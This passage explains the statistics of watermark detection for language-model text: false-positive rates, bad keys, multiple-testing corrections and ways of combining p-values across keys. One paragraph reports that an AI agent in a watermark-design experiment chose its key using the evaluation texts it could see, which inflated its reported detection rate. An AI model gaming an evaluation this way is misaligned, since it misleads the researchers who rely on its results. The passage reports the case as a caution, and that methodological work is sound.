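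The second step matters most, because 1.5 million documents are enough to measure even quite low rates. A useful rule is to test enough unmarked texts to expect about 100 false matches, which measures the rate to within about 10% of its value (one standard deviation). That takes 10,000 texts for a threshold of 1%, 100,000 for 0.1%, and 100 million for one in a million. Testers with many keys need the strictest thresholds and therefore the largest samples, so a direct check soon becomes impractical for user-level keys. A check on Wikipedia also doesn't measure the rate on emails or code.

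The provider must report results on texts that were not used to choose the key. Gloaguen and colleagues had AI agents invent new watermarks, and in an early version of the experiment the agents could see the evaluation texts. One agent searched for the key that made its watermark easiest to detect on those texts and achieved 100% detection after paraphrasing. When the researchers re-evaluated the scheme with five random keys, the worst key gave 92% detection. This example concerns power, but a provider could similarly understate its false-positive rate by choosing the key that gives the fewest false positives on the evaluation texts.

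### A threshold that covers almost every key

A provider that cannot measure the false-positive rate on every kind of text it will meet can lower the p-value threshold until almost every key has an acceptable rate. Dao and colleagues call this PAC-validity, after the "probably approximately correct" framework in machine learning. The provider chooses α′, the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate for a key, and δ, the highest acceptable probability of drawing a key whose rate exceeds α′. A detector with marginally valid p-values meets both limits if it reports a match only when the p-value is at most α′ × δ.

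The proof takes one line. Let F be the false-positive rate of a randomly drawn key at this threshold. Marginal validity means that the average of F is at most α′δ, and Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, then gives

P(F > α′) ≤ (average of F) / α′ ≤ α′δ / α′ = δ.

To keep the overall risk at α, the provider needs α′ + δ ≤ α, because a false match requires either a bad key or a chance match with a good one. Splitting α equally between α′ and δ gives the least strict threshold, (α/2) × (α/2) = α²/4. For α = 1%, the threshold is 0.0025%, or one in 40,000.

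For example, at a threshold of 0.0025%, the average false-positive rate over 1,000 equally likely keys is at most 0.0025%. At most five of those keys can have rates above 0.5%, because six would raise the average above 0.003% even if the other 994 never flagged anything.

The argument makes no assumption about how keys fail, and Dao and colleagues prove that without such an assumption no higher threshold gives the same guarantee. In their experiments, the stricter threshold left no bad keys for any of the six schemes in the table, on any corpus. But the guarantee applies to only one kind of text at a time. A key that is safe for news articles could still be one of the few bad keys for code, so a provider that wants one key to be safe for several kinds of text needs an even lower threshold.

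The method cannot give the Bayesian score a marginally valid p-value for arbitrary text. With n calibration texts, a calibrated p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.0025% would take about 40,000 texts for each key. Even then, the p-value would be valid only if the calibration texts were exchangeable with the tested text.

Stricter thresholds reduce detection power. On marked texts of 1,000 tokens, Dao and colleagues found that detection fell from 99.8% to 99.3% for the green list, from 97.8% to 93.4% for SynthID-Text's mean score and from 99.4% to 89.4% for GaussMark. It stayed at 99.9% for textGrain. The loss is much larger for short texts. In the earlier green-list example, the change from 1% to 0.0025% would cut detection from about 69% to 11% for passages with 200 scored tokens, and from about 95% to 48% for those with 400. With 1,000 scored tokens, the detector would still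 catch about 99%.

Dao and colleagues credit Gloaguen and colleagues with an earlier version of this remedy. That version multiplies every p-value by 1/β, where β is the share of keys allowed to exceed the stated false-positive rate. With β = 5%, the detector multiplies by 20, so a target of 1% requires an original p-value of 0.05% or less. This threshold is less strict than 0.0025% because it allows one key in 20 to exceed the target.

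Their results are also the best argument against using such a correction everywhere. They tested watermarks with 1,000 random keys and 20,000 unmarked texts per key, drawn from chatbot conversations and from Wikipedia in ten languages. Aaronson's method and SynthID-Text failed without a correction, as did 23 of the 52 submissions from the AI agents. But the failures were mostly slight, and multiplying the p-values by 1.08 or less was enough for all but one submission to pass. The full factor of 20 reduced detection of paraphrased text by an average of 16.3 percentage points compared with the smallest factor that passed.

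The choice between a measured correction factor and a guaranteed threshold depends on how well the provider knows the texts it will test. A small measured factor is enough for texts similar to those it was measured on, but a mixture of ten languages probably hides problems that one narrow corpus would expose. For instance, TextSeal passed the test on the ten-language mixture without correction, although Dao and colleagues found that 14.2% of its keys were bad on court opinions. A publisher that checks only its own novels could reasonably measure its key's false-positive rate on novels and keep the test's statistical power. A provider that answers queries from courts and employers about any text has a much stronger reason to use the guaranteed threshold.

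### Bad keys in a set of several

Testing several keys raises the chance that at least one of them is bad. If 14.7% of keys are bad, as with the green list on patents, the probability that ten random keys include at least one bad key is 1 − 0.853¹⁰, or about 80%. If 5.1% are bad, the rate found for SynthID-Text's mean score on its worst corpus, the probability is about 41%.

The upper limit from the previous section still holds on average. If each key's rate averages at most 1% over random draws, the family-wise error rate for ten keys averages at most 10%, even if some of the keys are bad. But a provider draws its ten keys once and may keep them for years, so the people whose texts it tests face the error rate of that particular set, which can be above 10%.

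Dividing the threshold by the number of keys does not guarantee the family-wise error rate when false-positive rates vary between keys. Suppose the provider wants a family-wise rate of 1% and tests each of ten keys at 0.1%. Suppose also that, at this threshold, 90% of keys never flag unmarked text and the other 10%, the bad keys, flag 1% of it, so the average rate across keys is 0.1%. About 35% of sets of ten contain no bad key and never produce a false match. Another 39% contain exactly one and have an error rate of 1%. The remaining 26% contain two or more and have an error rate of about 2% or higher. The threshold needed to guarantee the 1% rate therefore has to fall further as keys are added, because each new key may be bad.

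False matches also concentrate on the bad keys, which produce all of them in this example. A tester who tries ten keys and gets one match should therefore run the matching key on a large sample of unmarked texts of the same kind, at the same threshold. If the key flags a much larger share of them than the stated false-positive rate, the match is much weaker evidence than its p-value suggests.

One badly calibrated detector can account for most of the false-positive risk in a mixed set. Suppose a fact-checker submits a Python file to three providers, each with a stated false-positive rate of 1%. The chance of at least one false match appears to be at most 3%. But if one provider uses a Bayesian score calibrated only on web pages, and the score behaves as it did in the experiments by Dao and colleagues, that chance is about 34% or more, nearly all of it from that detector.

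## Lowering the threshold for the number of keys tested

To keep the family-wise error rate at or below α over K keys, a tester has to test each key at a stricter threshold than α. Several methods for setting this threshold exist. They differ in how they divide the permitted error among the keys and in what they assume about the tests, but most of these differences are small for watermark keys.

Nearly all multiple-testing corrections need valid p-values. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, under the null hypothesis, the chance that it is c or less is at most c, for every c between 0 and 1. A provider that has checked its detector only at a threshold of 1% does not know whether this condition holds at 0.001%, the threshold that a tester with 1,000 keys needs.

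Suppose a fact-checker tests a long article with ten keys and wants a family-wise error rate of at most 1%. Several people worked on the article, so it may carry more than one watermark. The lowest p-value is 0.0004, for provider B's current key. The next two are 0.00108, for a key that provider A has retired, and 0.0034, for A's current key. The other seven are 0.06, 0.17, 0.29, 0.44, 0.58, 0.73 and 0.91. Without correction, the first three keys match at the 1% level.

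### Equal shares: Bonferroni and Šidák

The Bonferroni method divides α equally among the K keys and reports a match if a key's p-value is at most α/K. The family-wise error rate cannot exceed the sum of the thresholds, which is K × α/K = α. With ten keys the threshold is 0.001, so only B's current key matches.

The fact-checker can also leave the threshold at 1% and multiply each p-value by ten, which gives the same decisions. B's current key then has an adjusted p-value of 0.004. Readers can correct a published p-value this way themselves if they know how many keys the tester tried.

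K has to include every search that the detectors have not already corrected for. If the fact-checker had also tried six tokenizers with each key, K would be 60, the threshold would be about 0.00017, and no key would match.

Šidák's method sets the threshold at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K), which is slightly less strict. The formula comes from setting the error rate for independent tests, 1 − (1 − t)^K, equal to α and solving for the threshold t. For ten keys the threshold is 0.0010045 instead of 0.001, which doesn't change the fact-checker's result.

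This derivation assumes that the p-values are independent. According to *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis of Multiple Test Procedures Under Dependence* (2024), Šidák's method is stricter than necessary when they are positively dependent and too lenient when they are negatively dependent. *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020) applies the method to correlated normal scores, but in two-sided tests, which count unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, whereas a watermark detector counts only high scores.

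In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) use Šidák's threshold for a scheme that picks one of several keys at random for each text. They acknowledge that they have not validated their assumption of independence between keys.

The independence assumption matters little in practice. Even under the worst possible dependence, the family-wise error rate cannot exceed K times Šidák's threshold, and for a 1% target that product is never more than 1.006%. But the gain from using Šidák's method is just as small, so a tester may as well use Bonferroni's, which doesn't need the assumption.

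### Holm's step-down method

Holm's method relaxes the threshold after each match. The tester sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with α/K. If it is higher, no key matches and the procedure ends. Otherwise that key matches, and the tester compares the second-lowest p-value with α/(K − 1), the third with α/(K − 2), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

In the example, B's current key has a p-value of 0.0004, which is below 0.001, so it matches. The next threshold is 0.01/9, or about 0.00111, and A's retired key matches with a p-value of 0.00108. The third threshold is 0.01/8, or 0.00125. A's current key has a p-value of 0.0034, which is above that threshold, so the procedure ends with two matches.

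To prove this, suppose the text carries no watermark from m of the K keys, and consider the first false match, if there is one. Every earlier match was correct, and at most K − m matches can be correct, so at least m keys remained and the threshold was at most α/m. A false match therefore requires at least one of the p-values of the m keys without a watermark in the text to be at or below α/m. By the Bonferroni argument, this happens with probability at most α.

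This proof holds however the tests are related. In *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, Holm (1979) argued that his method should always replace Bonferroni's because it never detects fewer effects and usually detects more. His example had ten independent tests and a family-wise error rate of 5%. Four of the tests had no effect to detect, four had very strong effects and two had moderate ones. Bonferroni's method detected both moderate effects 44% of the time, compared with 57% for Holm's.

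Watermark testers have less to gain from Holm's method. If the text carries at most one mark and the first match is correct, the more lenient thresholds that follow can only add false matches, though the overall false-positive rate stays within α. A claim that some AI system marked the text depends only on the first step, which is the Bonferroni test. Holm's method helps when a text carries two or more marks and the tester wants to identify each of them, but with ten keys the benefit is slight. For a watermark that raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%, moving the threshold from 0.001 to 0.00111 reduces the text needed by about seven tokens.

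### Unequal shares for likelier keys

The Bonferroni proof needs the thresholds to add up to α, but they can differ between keys. In the weighted version, key i matches if its p-value is at most wᵢ × α/K, where the weights wᵢ are zero or more and average one, so the thresholds still sum to α.

Suppose the article's lead author has admitted to using provider A's chatbot last month. The fact-checker might then give half the budget to A's current key and split the rest equally among the other nine. A's current key has a threshold of 0.005 and matches with a p-value of 0.0034. Each of the others has a threshold of about 0.00056, so B's current key still matches with a p-value of 0.0004, but A's retired key does not.

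The tester has to fix the weights before seeing any results. A tester who waits and then assigns nearly all of the allowed false-positive rate to the key with the lowest p-value is running an uncorrected test.

Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, studied how to weight tests in genetic research, where a study may test a million places on the genome. They found that giving large weights to a few tests greatly increases power when the guess is right and reduces it very little when the guess is wrong. The same holds for keys. Suppose a company with 1,000 user keys already suspects one user and tests a marked passage of 400 scored tokens. If every key gets an equal share of the allowed false-positive rate, the test detects any given user's mark about 40% of the time. If the suspect's key gets half, detection rises to about 92% for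 that user and falls to about 32% for each of the others.

The most likely key should not always get the largest share of the error budget. Roeder and Wasserman's optimal weights are largest for moderate effects, because very strong effects will pass even a strict threshold and very weak ones will fail even a lenient one. If provider B's watermark is so strong that a marked article of this length would almost always have a p-value below one in a million, B's key needs hardly any of the budget.

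### A budget for keys added later

Bonferroni's method requires the tester to know K in advance. This is difficult for a fact-checker who expects to retest the same article next year, when more providers may have opened their detectors. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) addresses the same problem in clinical trials that can add new treatments while they run.

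The usual solution is alpha-spending. The tester chooses in advance a sequence of shares whose sum never exceeds one, and gives each new test the next share of α as its threshold. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) describes this as Bonferroni's method for an open-ended sequence of tests. It controls the familywise error rate under any dependence between the tests, because the thresholds never add up to more than α.

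For example, the fact-checker could allocate half the budget to this year's keys, a quarter to next year's, an eighth to those of the year after, and so on. Each of the ten current keys then has a threshold of 0.0005, and B's current key still matches. If five new keys arrive next year, they split 0.0025, which is also 0.0005 each. Five more the year after would get only 0.00025 each. Later keys therefore have stricter thresholds unless fewer of them arrive.

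Holm's method fits this setting poorly because it has to sort all the p-values before making any decision. Tian and Ramdas prove that when a key matches, the tester can instead pass its share on to later keys. This too holds under any dependence between the p-values. In their simulations this made almost no difference unless the real effects came early in the sequence. They also offer a much more powerful method, but it requires the p-values to be independent, or dependent only on others close to them in the sequence.

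A reserve is necessary only when someone may test the same text again to support the same claim. A provider that tests each text once can set K to the number of keys it holds on the day of the test.

### Calibrating the smallest p-value

The tester can also measure how low the smallest of the K p-values tends to be on unmarked text. Statisticians call this the minP method. The fact-checker collects 10,000 unmarked news articles, runs all ten detectors on each and records the smallest p-value every time. The adjusted p-value of the article under test is

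(1 + the number of calibration articles whose smallest p-value is at least as low) / 10,001.

If the keys are independent and perform as stated, about 40 of the 10,000 articles will have a smallest p-value of 0.0004 or less, so B's current key has an adjusted p-value of about 0.004 and counts as a match. About 107 will have a smallest p-value of 0.00108 or less, so A's retired key has an adjusted p-value of about 0.011, slightly too high to count as a match.

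The proof is the same as for any calibrated p-value. If the new article is like another draw from the collection, its smallest p-value is equally likely to take any rank among the 10,001, so the chance that it is among the lowest 1% is at most 1%. As with WinMax, this requires no assumption about dependence, and the individual p-values need not be accurate. When a detector gives only raw scores, Wang and Li suggest calibrating the highest score in the same way. The scores should be on a common scale, because otherwise a detector with large scores will always supply the maximum.

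For some tests, this method is useful mainly because it accounts for dependence between results. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) describes a detector that searches many overlapping stretches of a DNA sequence for a watermark. Neighbouring stretches give similar results, so a Bonferroni correction for all of them was much stricter than necessary, and the actual false-positive rates were 5.4 and 9.5 times lower than the target for the two models tested. Separate keys offer almost no such benefit, because with ten independent keys Bonferroni's method already gives a family-wise error rate of 0.9955% when the target is 1%. A tester with several keys would therefore calibrate mainly to protect against incorrect p-values.

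With this protection, one faulty detector can prevent another detector's key from matching. If one of the ten detectors is faulty and returns 0.0004 or less for 2% of unmarked articles, about 235 calibration articles will have a smallest p-value that low. B's key then gets an adjusted p-value of about 0.024 and no longer matches, even though B's detector works correctly. The fact-checker should look for a faulty detector in the calibration results and drop it before testing the article.

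The guarantee is also narrower than Bonferroni's. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) notes that in general the method controls the family-wise error rate only "weakly", which here means for texts that carry none of the marks. This is enough to support the claim that some system marked the text. If the article does carry A's mark, limiting false matches with B's key also requires assuming that B's detector treats A's text like unmarked text. This assumption is reasonable for independently drawn keys, and a tester can check it by including other systems' output in the calibration collection.

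A provider with the detection software can also calibrate by keeping the text fixed and drawing new keys. It draws 999 random sets of ten keys, tests the article with each set, and ranks the result from its real set among the others. If the article is unmarked, the real set is one more random draw, so the test is valid on average over keys for any text, including source code. Dao and colleagues mention an earlier watermark whose p-values come from freshly drawn keys in this way. This calibration accounts for unusual texts but not unusual keys, because a key prone to false positives remains so across texts.

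Here are the results of all these methods for the fact-checker's ten p-values.

| Method | Threshold for each key | Keys that match |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.01 | B current, A retired, A current |
| Bonferroni | 0.001 | B current |
| Šidák | 0.0010045 | B current |
| Holm | 0.001, then 0.00111, then 0.00125 | B current, A retired |
| Weighted, half the budget on A's current key | 0.005 for that key, 0.00056 for the others | B current, A current |
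| Half the budget kept for later keys | 0.0005 | B current |
| Smallest p-value, calibrated | about 0.001 | B current |

B's current key matches under every method, but whether either of A's keys matches depends on the method. Trying every method and reporting the most convenient result is another form of multiple testing, so the tester should specify the method in a plan written beforehand.

### Whether a second match corroborates the first

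If each of two keys falsely matches 1% of unmarked texts, and these false matches are independent, both keys will match only about one unmarked text in 10,000. The rate can be much higher if the same texts tend to match both keys, in which case a second match may add little evidence to the first.

It is correct for any single unmarked text, even an unusual one, when the two keys are drawn independently, because the text is fixed and each p-value depends only on its own key.

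A provider instead fixes its keys and tests many texts. Suppose 10% of the texts are source code, and each of two keys falsely flags 10% of the code and nothing else. Each key then has an overall false-positive rate of 1%, as stated. If the two keys act independently within the code, both flag 10% × 10% × 10% of all texts, or one in 1,000. Multiplying the two 1% rates would predict only one in 10,000. Once the first key has falsely flagged a text, the second also flags it 10% of the time instead of 1%, because the text must be code.

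The corrections still hold when false matches cluster. In this example the chance of at least one false match is 1.9%, slightly below the 1.99% for independent tests and within Bonferroni's limit of 2%. However, a tester would be wrong to treat the second match as independent corroboration.

False matches can cluster for two reasons. The two keys may both happen to give high scores to phrases that are common in one kind of text, or the detector may give false positives on that kind of text with almost any key. The second problem is worse. In Dao and colleagues' tests, SynthID-Text's Bayesian score flagged an average of 34% of Python files, so two independently drawn keys would both flag at least 0.34², or nearly 12%, of those files. That is more than 1,000 times the 0.01% expected if each key had its stated 1% false-positive rate and their errors were independent.

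A provider can measure the clustering directly by testing 10,000 unmarked texts of the relevant kind with the first key, then testing the 100 or so that match with the second. About one of those should match again if the keys' false positives are independent. If ten do, a second match adds much less evidence than its p-value implies.

### A threshold that also allows for bad keys

The threshold α/K does not protect against drawing a set of keys that includes bad ones. Dao and colleagues' PAC-validity threshold of α²/4 limits this risk for one key, and the same argument extends to K keys if one applies Markov's inequality to the family-wise error rate. (The extension is a new derivation and not one of their results.)

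Let t be the threshold for each key, and let F be the family-wise error rate of a randomly drawn set of K keys on one kind of text. If the p-values are marginally valid, each key's false-positive rate averages at most t, so F averages at most Kt. Markov's inequality then gives

P(F > α′) ≤ (average of F) / α′ ≤ Kt / α′.

The right-hand side equals δ when t = α′δ/K. Setting α′ and δ both to α/2, as in the case of one key, gives a threshold of

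t = α² / (4K).

For ten keys and a target of 1%, the threshold for each key is 0.00025%, or one in 400,000. With this threshold, the chance of drawing a set of ten keys with a family-wise error rate above 0.5% is at most 0.5%. The derivation does not assume that the keys are independent.

Applying the inequality to the whole family of keys gives a less strict threshold than applying it to each key separately. Requiring each key to have a false-positive rate of at most α′/K, except with probability at most δ/K, also works, but it lowers the threshold to α²/(4K²). For ten keys, that is ten times stricter than necessary, with no benefit to the person whose text is under test.

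Like the threshold for one key, the lowered threshold may be stricter than necessary for a provider's usual texts, and its guarantee covers one kind of text at a time.

### How much more text the correction requires

With a stricter threshold, a tester misses more marked texts unless the texts are longer. For the earlier example of a watermark that raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%, the tester needs more scored tokens to detect it 95% of the time as the threshold gets stricter.

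In n tokens, chance gives n/2 matches with a standard deviation of 0.5√n. Marked text gives 0.6n matches with a standard deviation of √0.24 × √n, or about 0.49√n. If z is the z-score that corresponds to the threshold, the detector requires n/2 + 0.5z√n matches. For 95% power, this has to lie 1.645 standard deviations below the marked average, so

0.1n = 0.5z√n + 1.645 × 0.49√n,

and therefore n = 100 × (0.5z + 0.806)². The next table gives the result for a family-wise error rate of 1%, rounded to the nearest ten tokens.

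| Keys tested | Bonferroni threshold | Tokens needed | Threshold that allows for bad keys | Tokens needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 390 | 1 in 40,000 | 800 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 550 | 1 in 400,000 | 950 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 710 | 1 in 4 million | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 860 | 1 in 40 million | 1,250 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of keys requires only about 150 to 160 more tokens, because the chance of reaching a given score falls very quickly as that score rises. Testing a million keys would take about 1,300 tokens with Bonferroni's threshold. Protection against bad keys requires about 400 more tokens, whatever the number of keys, so testing a single key with this protection takes about as many tokens as testing 1,000 keys without it.

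These lengths assume a fairly strong watermark and unedited text. If editing reduces the share of green tokens from 60% to 55%, the tester needs about 1,570 tokens for one key and 3,480 for 1,000 keys. A long article may still be enough, but an email or a product review will not be. For short texts, the most effective remedy is to narrow the claim before testing so that fewer keys are needed, though the text may be too short to test with even one key.

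### How many calibration texts the correction requires

Strict thresholds also put a burden on detectors that calibrate their p-values. Since the lowest possible p-value with n calibration texts is 1/(n + 1), a key can pass Bonferroni's threshold only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ α/K. The detector therefore needs

n ≥ K/α − 1

calibration texts. At a family-wise rate of 1%, that means 999 texts for ten keys and 99,999 for 1,000 keys. With fewer, no text can ever match, however strong its watermark. The same texts can serve for every key, but each key has to be run on all of them, and for 1,000 keys that comes to about 100 million tests.

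Calibrating the smallest p-value avoids most of this, because only one adjusted p-value is compared with α. The tester then needs at least 1/α − 1 texts, or 99 for α = 1%, however many keys are tested. The p-values being compared must come from a formula, because calibrating each key separately would bring back the old limit. Raw scores also work if they are on a common scale. With only 99 texts, the false-positive rate is 1% only on average over possible collections, so a tester who wants to rely on the result should use closer to 10,000.

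### Detectors that answer only yes or no

All these corrections need p-values, or at least scores. Suppose a fact-checker sends an article to ten providers, each of which answers yes or no at a fixed threshold of 1%, and one says yes. Bonferroni's method requires that provider's p-value to be at most 0.001. The fact-checker can't tell whether it was, because the provider would answer yes whether the p-value was 0.009 or one in a billion.

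If a detector answers yes for 1% of unmarked texts, the lowest valid p-value for a yes is 0.01. Correcting for ten keys raises it to 0.1, which is well above the target, and no later calculation can lower it. Sending the same text again does not help, because the detector will give the same answer.

The fact-checker can still report the result honestly by stating that she consulted ten detectors and that the chance of at least one false match was up to 10%. To make a stronger claim, she has to ask the provider for the p-value or a second answer at a stricter threshold.

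If the provider refuses, she can plan in advance to submit the two halves of each text separately and count a match only when the same provider says yes to both. An unmarked text whose halves share no phrases would match a given key about once in 10,000 times, and at least one of the ten keys at most once in 1,000. But this method misses more marked texts. With 400 scored tokens and the watermark from the length calculation, both halves of a marked text would match about 48% of the time, whereas a single test of the whole text at 0.001 would succeed about 81% of the time. Splitting the text also protects less against a bad key, which may favour the same common phrases in both halves.

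Another idea is to require matches from at least two of the ten providers' detectors. If the tests are independent, this rule would flag only 0.43% of unmarked texts, which is below 1%. But it would also flag few marked texts, because a text from one AI system normally carries one mark, so the second match has to be false. Even if the right detector finds its mark 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of the other nine also reports a match is only about 9%, so the rule's power falls to about 8%. Aremu and colleagues, whose scheme puts one key's mark in each text, treat two or more matches as a sign of forgery.

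## Combining several keys into a single test

The corrections described so far treat each key as a separate chance of a false match. When a provider embeds several keys in the same text, the tester can instead combine the evidence from all of them into one p-value. This p-value needs no correction for the number of keys if the tester fixed the keys and the method of combining them in advance.

Suppose a provider embeds two green-list watermarks in every text, and a passage with 200 scored tokens has 113 matches with each key. Each count is 1.84 standard deviations above the expected 100, for a p-value of about 0.03, so neither result is significant at the 1% level. Together the keys have 226 matches out of 400, which is 2.6 standard deviations above the expected 200, with a standard deviation of 10. The combined p-value is about 0.005, which is significant at the 1% level.

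### Adding scores inside one detector

SynthID-Text's mean score combines the evidence from all the tournament layers in this way. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) generally uses 30 layers, so the score for a 400-token text averages 12,000 values. One key is enough for all the layers because the software includes the layer number in the hash, which gives each layer a pattern unrelated to the others.

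*TextSeal* tests SynthID-Text with a weighted average whose weights fall steadily from the first layer to the last, since later layers carry a weaker mark. This is still one test because the weights depend only on the layer number, not on the text.

The TextSeal watermark uses two keys for a different reason. It builds on Aaronson's Gumbel-max method, which always gives the same answer to the same prompt if the key stays the same. To restore some variety, the software picks one of two keys at random for each token, using the second with probability α (0.1 by default). The detector has no record of which key was used for each token, so it scores every token with both keys and adds the scores with weights of 1 − α and α. The paper calls this early fusion, because the detector combines the scores token by token before calculating a p-value.

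Switching between keys weakens the watermark. When one test combines the keys (early fusion), the expected z-score is about 90.5% of the single-key value at the default setting. With an even split it is 71%, so detection requires twice as much text as with a single key. Running a separate test for each key and keeping the stronger result would give about 90% at the default setting and 50% with an even split. Early fusion therefore makes almost no difference at the default setting, but it halves the text required with an even split.

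*TextSeal* argues that early fusion must also beat Fisher's method, which combines the two keys' p-values afterwards, because a combined test cannot be stronger than its strongest key. This is roughly true of a test that uses only the smallest p-value, but not of combined tests in general. For example, with an even split, adding the two keys' overall z-scores and dividing by √2 gives exactly the same result as early fusion. The experiments are better evidence, because early fusion clearly outperformed Fisher's method when the two produced equally varied text.

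The paper also reports false-positive rates on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The basic detector's measured rate closely followed the threshold down to about one in 10,000, at which a million passages should give about 100 false matches. A second version, which gives more weight to tokens where the model had a real choice, did not exceed its stated rates. These results are good evidence that the formula for the combined score is right on average for encyclopedia articles. They do not contradict Dao and colleagues' finding that some TextSeal keys were bad on court opinions, which are a different kind of text.

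### Why more keys eventually stop helping

In *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply several keys to every token. Their framework, ENS, starts with an unbiased watermark, which leaves each token's probability unchanged on average over random keys. The first key adjusts the model's probabilities, the second adjusts the result, and so on. The model then draws a token from the final probabilities. The detector scores the text with each key, adds the scores, and compares the sum with one threshold.

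If each key's signal were as strong as when the key is used alone, n keys would multiply the signal by n and the noise by only √n, so five keys would raise the z-score by a factor of about 2.2. But adding keys weakens each one's signal, because few tokens are on every key's green list. If each list contains half the vocabulary, only about 3% of tokens are on all five lists, and about 0.1% are on all ten. Often none of those tokens would make sense as the next word.

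Wu and colleagues model this trade-off with two quantities: γ, the share of the vocabulary on each green list, and ε, the factor by which each key boosts a green token's probability. In their model, the signal from each key is proportional to (εγ)ⁿ, and the evidence in a text of fixed length is proportional to

n × (εγ)²ⁿ.

The first factor grows with each added key, while the second shrinks. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 1.8, the product is 0.81 for one key, 1.74 for five, 1.22 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. It peaks at 1 / (2 ln(1/0.9)), or about 4.75 keys, so Wu and colleagues recommend four or five keys in this case.

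Their experiments show a similar pattern. They tested DiPmark, an unbiased relative of the green list, on 250-token texts at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. At one of the two strengths tested, the detection rate rose from 32% with one key to 67% with five, then fell to 63% with ten. MCmark, a stronger watermark, had less room to improve. Its detection rate was 90.4% with one key, 91.7% with three and 91.4% with five. The thresholds came from theory that assumes the keys' scores are independent, so the stated false-positive rates depend on that assumption.

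Wu and colleagues warn that this assumption of independence can fail, because the same secret keys are applied to overlapping or repeated phrases throughout a text. If a detector adds the scores of K keys and every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the sum is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent keys. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the false-positive rate of a nominal 1% test to about 2.5% with five keys and 4.6% with ten.

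Their remedy is to keep a list of phrases that have already occurred and leave the next token unmarked when one recurs. This only affects text that the provider's model writes, so to protect other people's text from false matches, the detector also has to skip repeats, as TextSeal's does.

Splitting a watermark among several keys can also be worse than using one. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) presents a method for companies that use someone else's model and cannot see its probabilities. The company asks the model for several candidate continuations, scores them all with its own key and keeps the best, with an adjustment for candidates that occur more than once. If one company's service runs on another's, each can add its own watermark this way, so the text carries nested watermarks. The companies can test for all the watermarks together by sharing only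 their p-values, not their keys.

One company can also nest several keys of its own. Bahri and Wieting compared this with using a single key, with 32 candidates for each token in both cases. A marked text outscored an unmarked one 97.8% of the time with one key and 96.3% of the time with five nested keys. Nested keys are therefore useful mainly when several parties each need their own mark.

### Combining p-values

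Detectors with different scoring systems cannot simply add their scores, but a tester can combine their p-values. Fisher's method, which Bahri and Wieting use for nested keys, multiplies the p-values together. Low p-values give a low product, but the product of several numbers below one is always fairly low, so it is not itself a p-value. The method corrects for this by calculating

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K)

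and comparing X with a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom, which is the distribution that X has when all K p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For two keys, the combined p-value is q × (1 − ln q), where q is the product of the two.

Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a z-score, adds the z-scores and divides the sum by √K. It also requires the p-values to be independent. *TRACE* (2026) describes a watermark with two independent keys for the records of AI agents' actions, and proves that both methods are valid for its two p-values. The methods are slightly stricter than necessary here because one p-value comes from a count, which must be a whole number.

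Fisher's method relies heavily on the keys' p-values being independent. In the extreme case where two keys always give the same p-value, a Fisher test at 1% would flag any text with a p-value of 0.036 or less, so its true false-positive rate would be 3.6%. In practice, a provider's fixed keys can violate the independence assumption when their false matches cluster in one kind of text, as in the earlier source-code example.

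Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, proposed a method that is much less sensitive to dependence. It converts each p-value to tan((0.5 − p)π) and takes a weighted average, T, with weights that add up to one. The combined p-value is

½ − arctan(T) / π.

If a p-value is uniform, its converted value has a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values so often that it has no mean. An average of independent Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single one, and so does an average of identical values. The formula is therefore exact when the keys are independent or always give the same p-value. Liu and Xie prove that, if every pair of test scores is jointly normal, the formula is also approximately right between these extremes and becomes more accurate as the p-value gets smaller. *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (Long,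 Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that the approximation also holds under looser conditions.

The method is weak for watermark tests because a high p-value for one key can cancel a low one for another. A p-value near one, from a text with unusually few matches, converts to a large negative number. With equal weights, 0.99999 for one key would exactly cancel 0.00001 for another. A detector that calibrates on sample texts can return a p-value of exactly one if every sample scores at least as high as the text. The formula then gives a combined p-value of one, regardless of the other keys' results.

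### Averaging e-values

A tester who wants a guarantee under any form of dependence can use e-values instead. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average on unmarked text is at most one. A large e-value is evidence of a mark because, by Markov's inequality, an unmarked text has at most a 1% chance of an e-value of 100 or more. The e-processes mentioned earlier are e-values updated as a text grows.

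*Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (2023) gives likelihood ratios as a common example of e-values. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the text is marked, divided by its probability if the text is unmarked. In the running example, where the watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%, each green token multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each red token multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The passage with 120 green tokens out of 200 has an e-value of 1.2¹²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰, or about 56. This is below the 100 needed at the 1% level, although the passage's p-value was about 0.003.

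E-values have less power, but they are much easier to combine than p-values, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls an important advantage. The average of several e-values is always an e-value, because dependence between them does not change the average's expected value. If the e-values are independent, their product is also an e-value. *E-values* (2019) contrasts averaging with Fisher's method, which loses its guarantee when the inputs are dependent.

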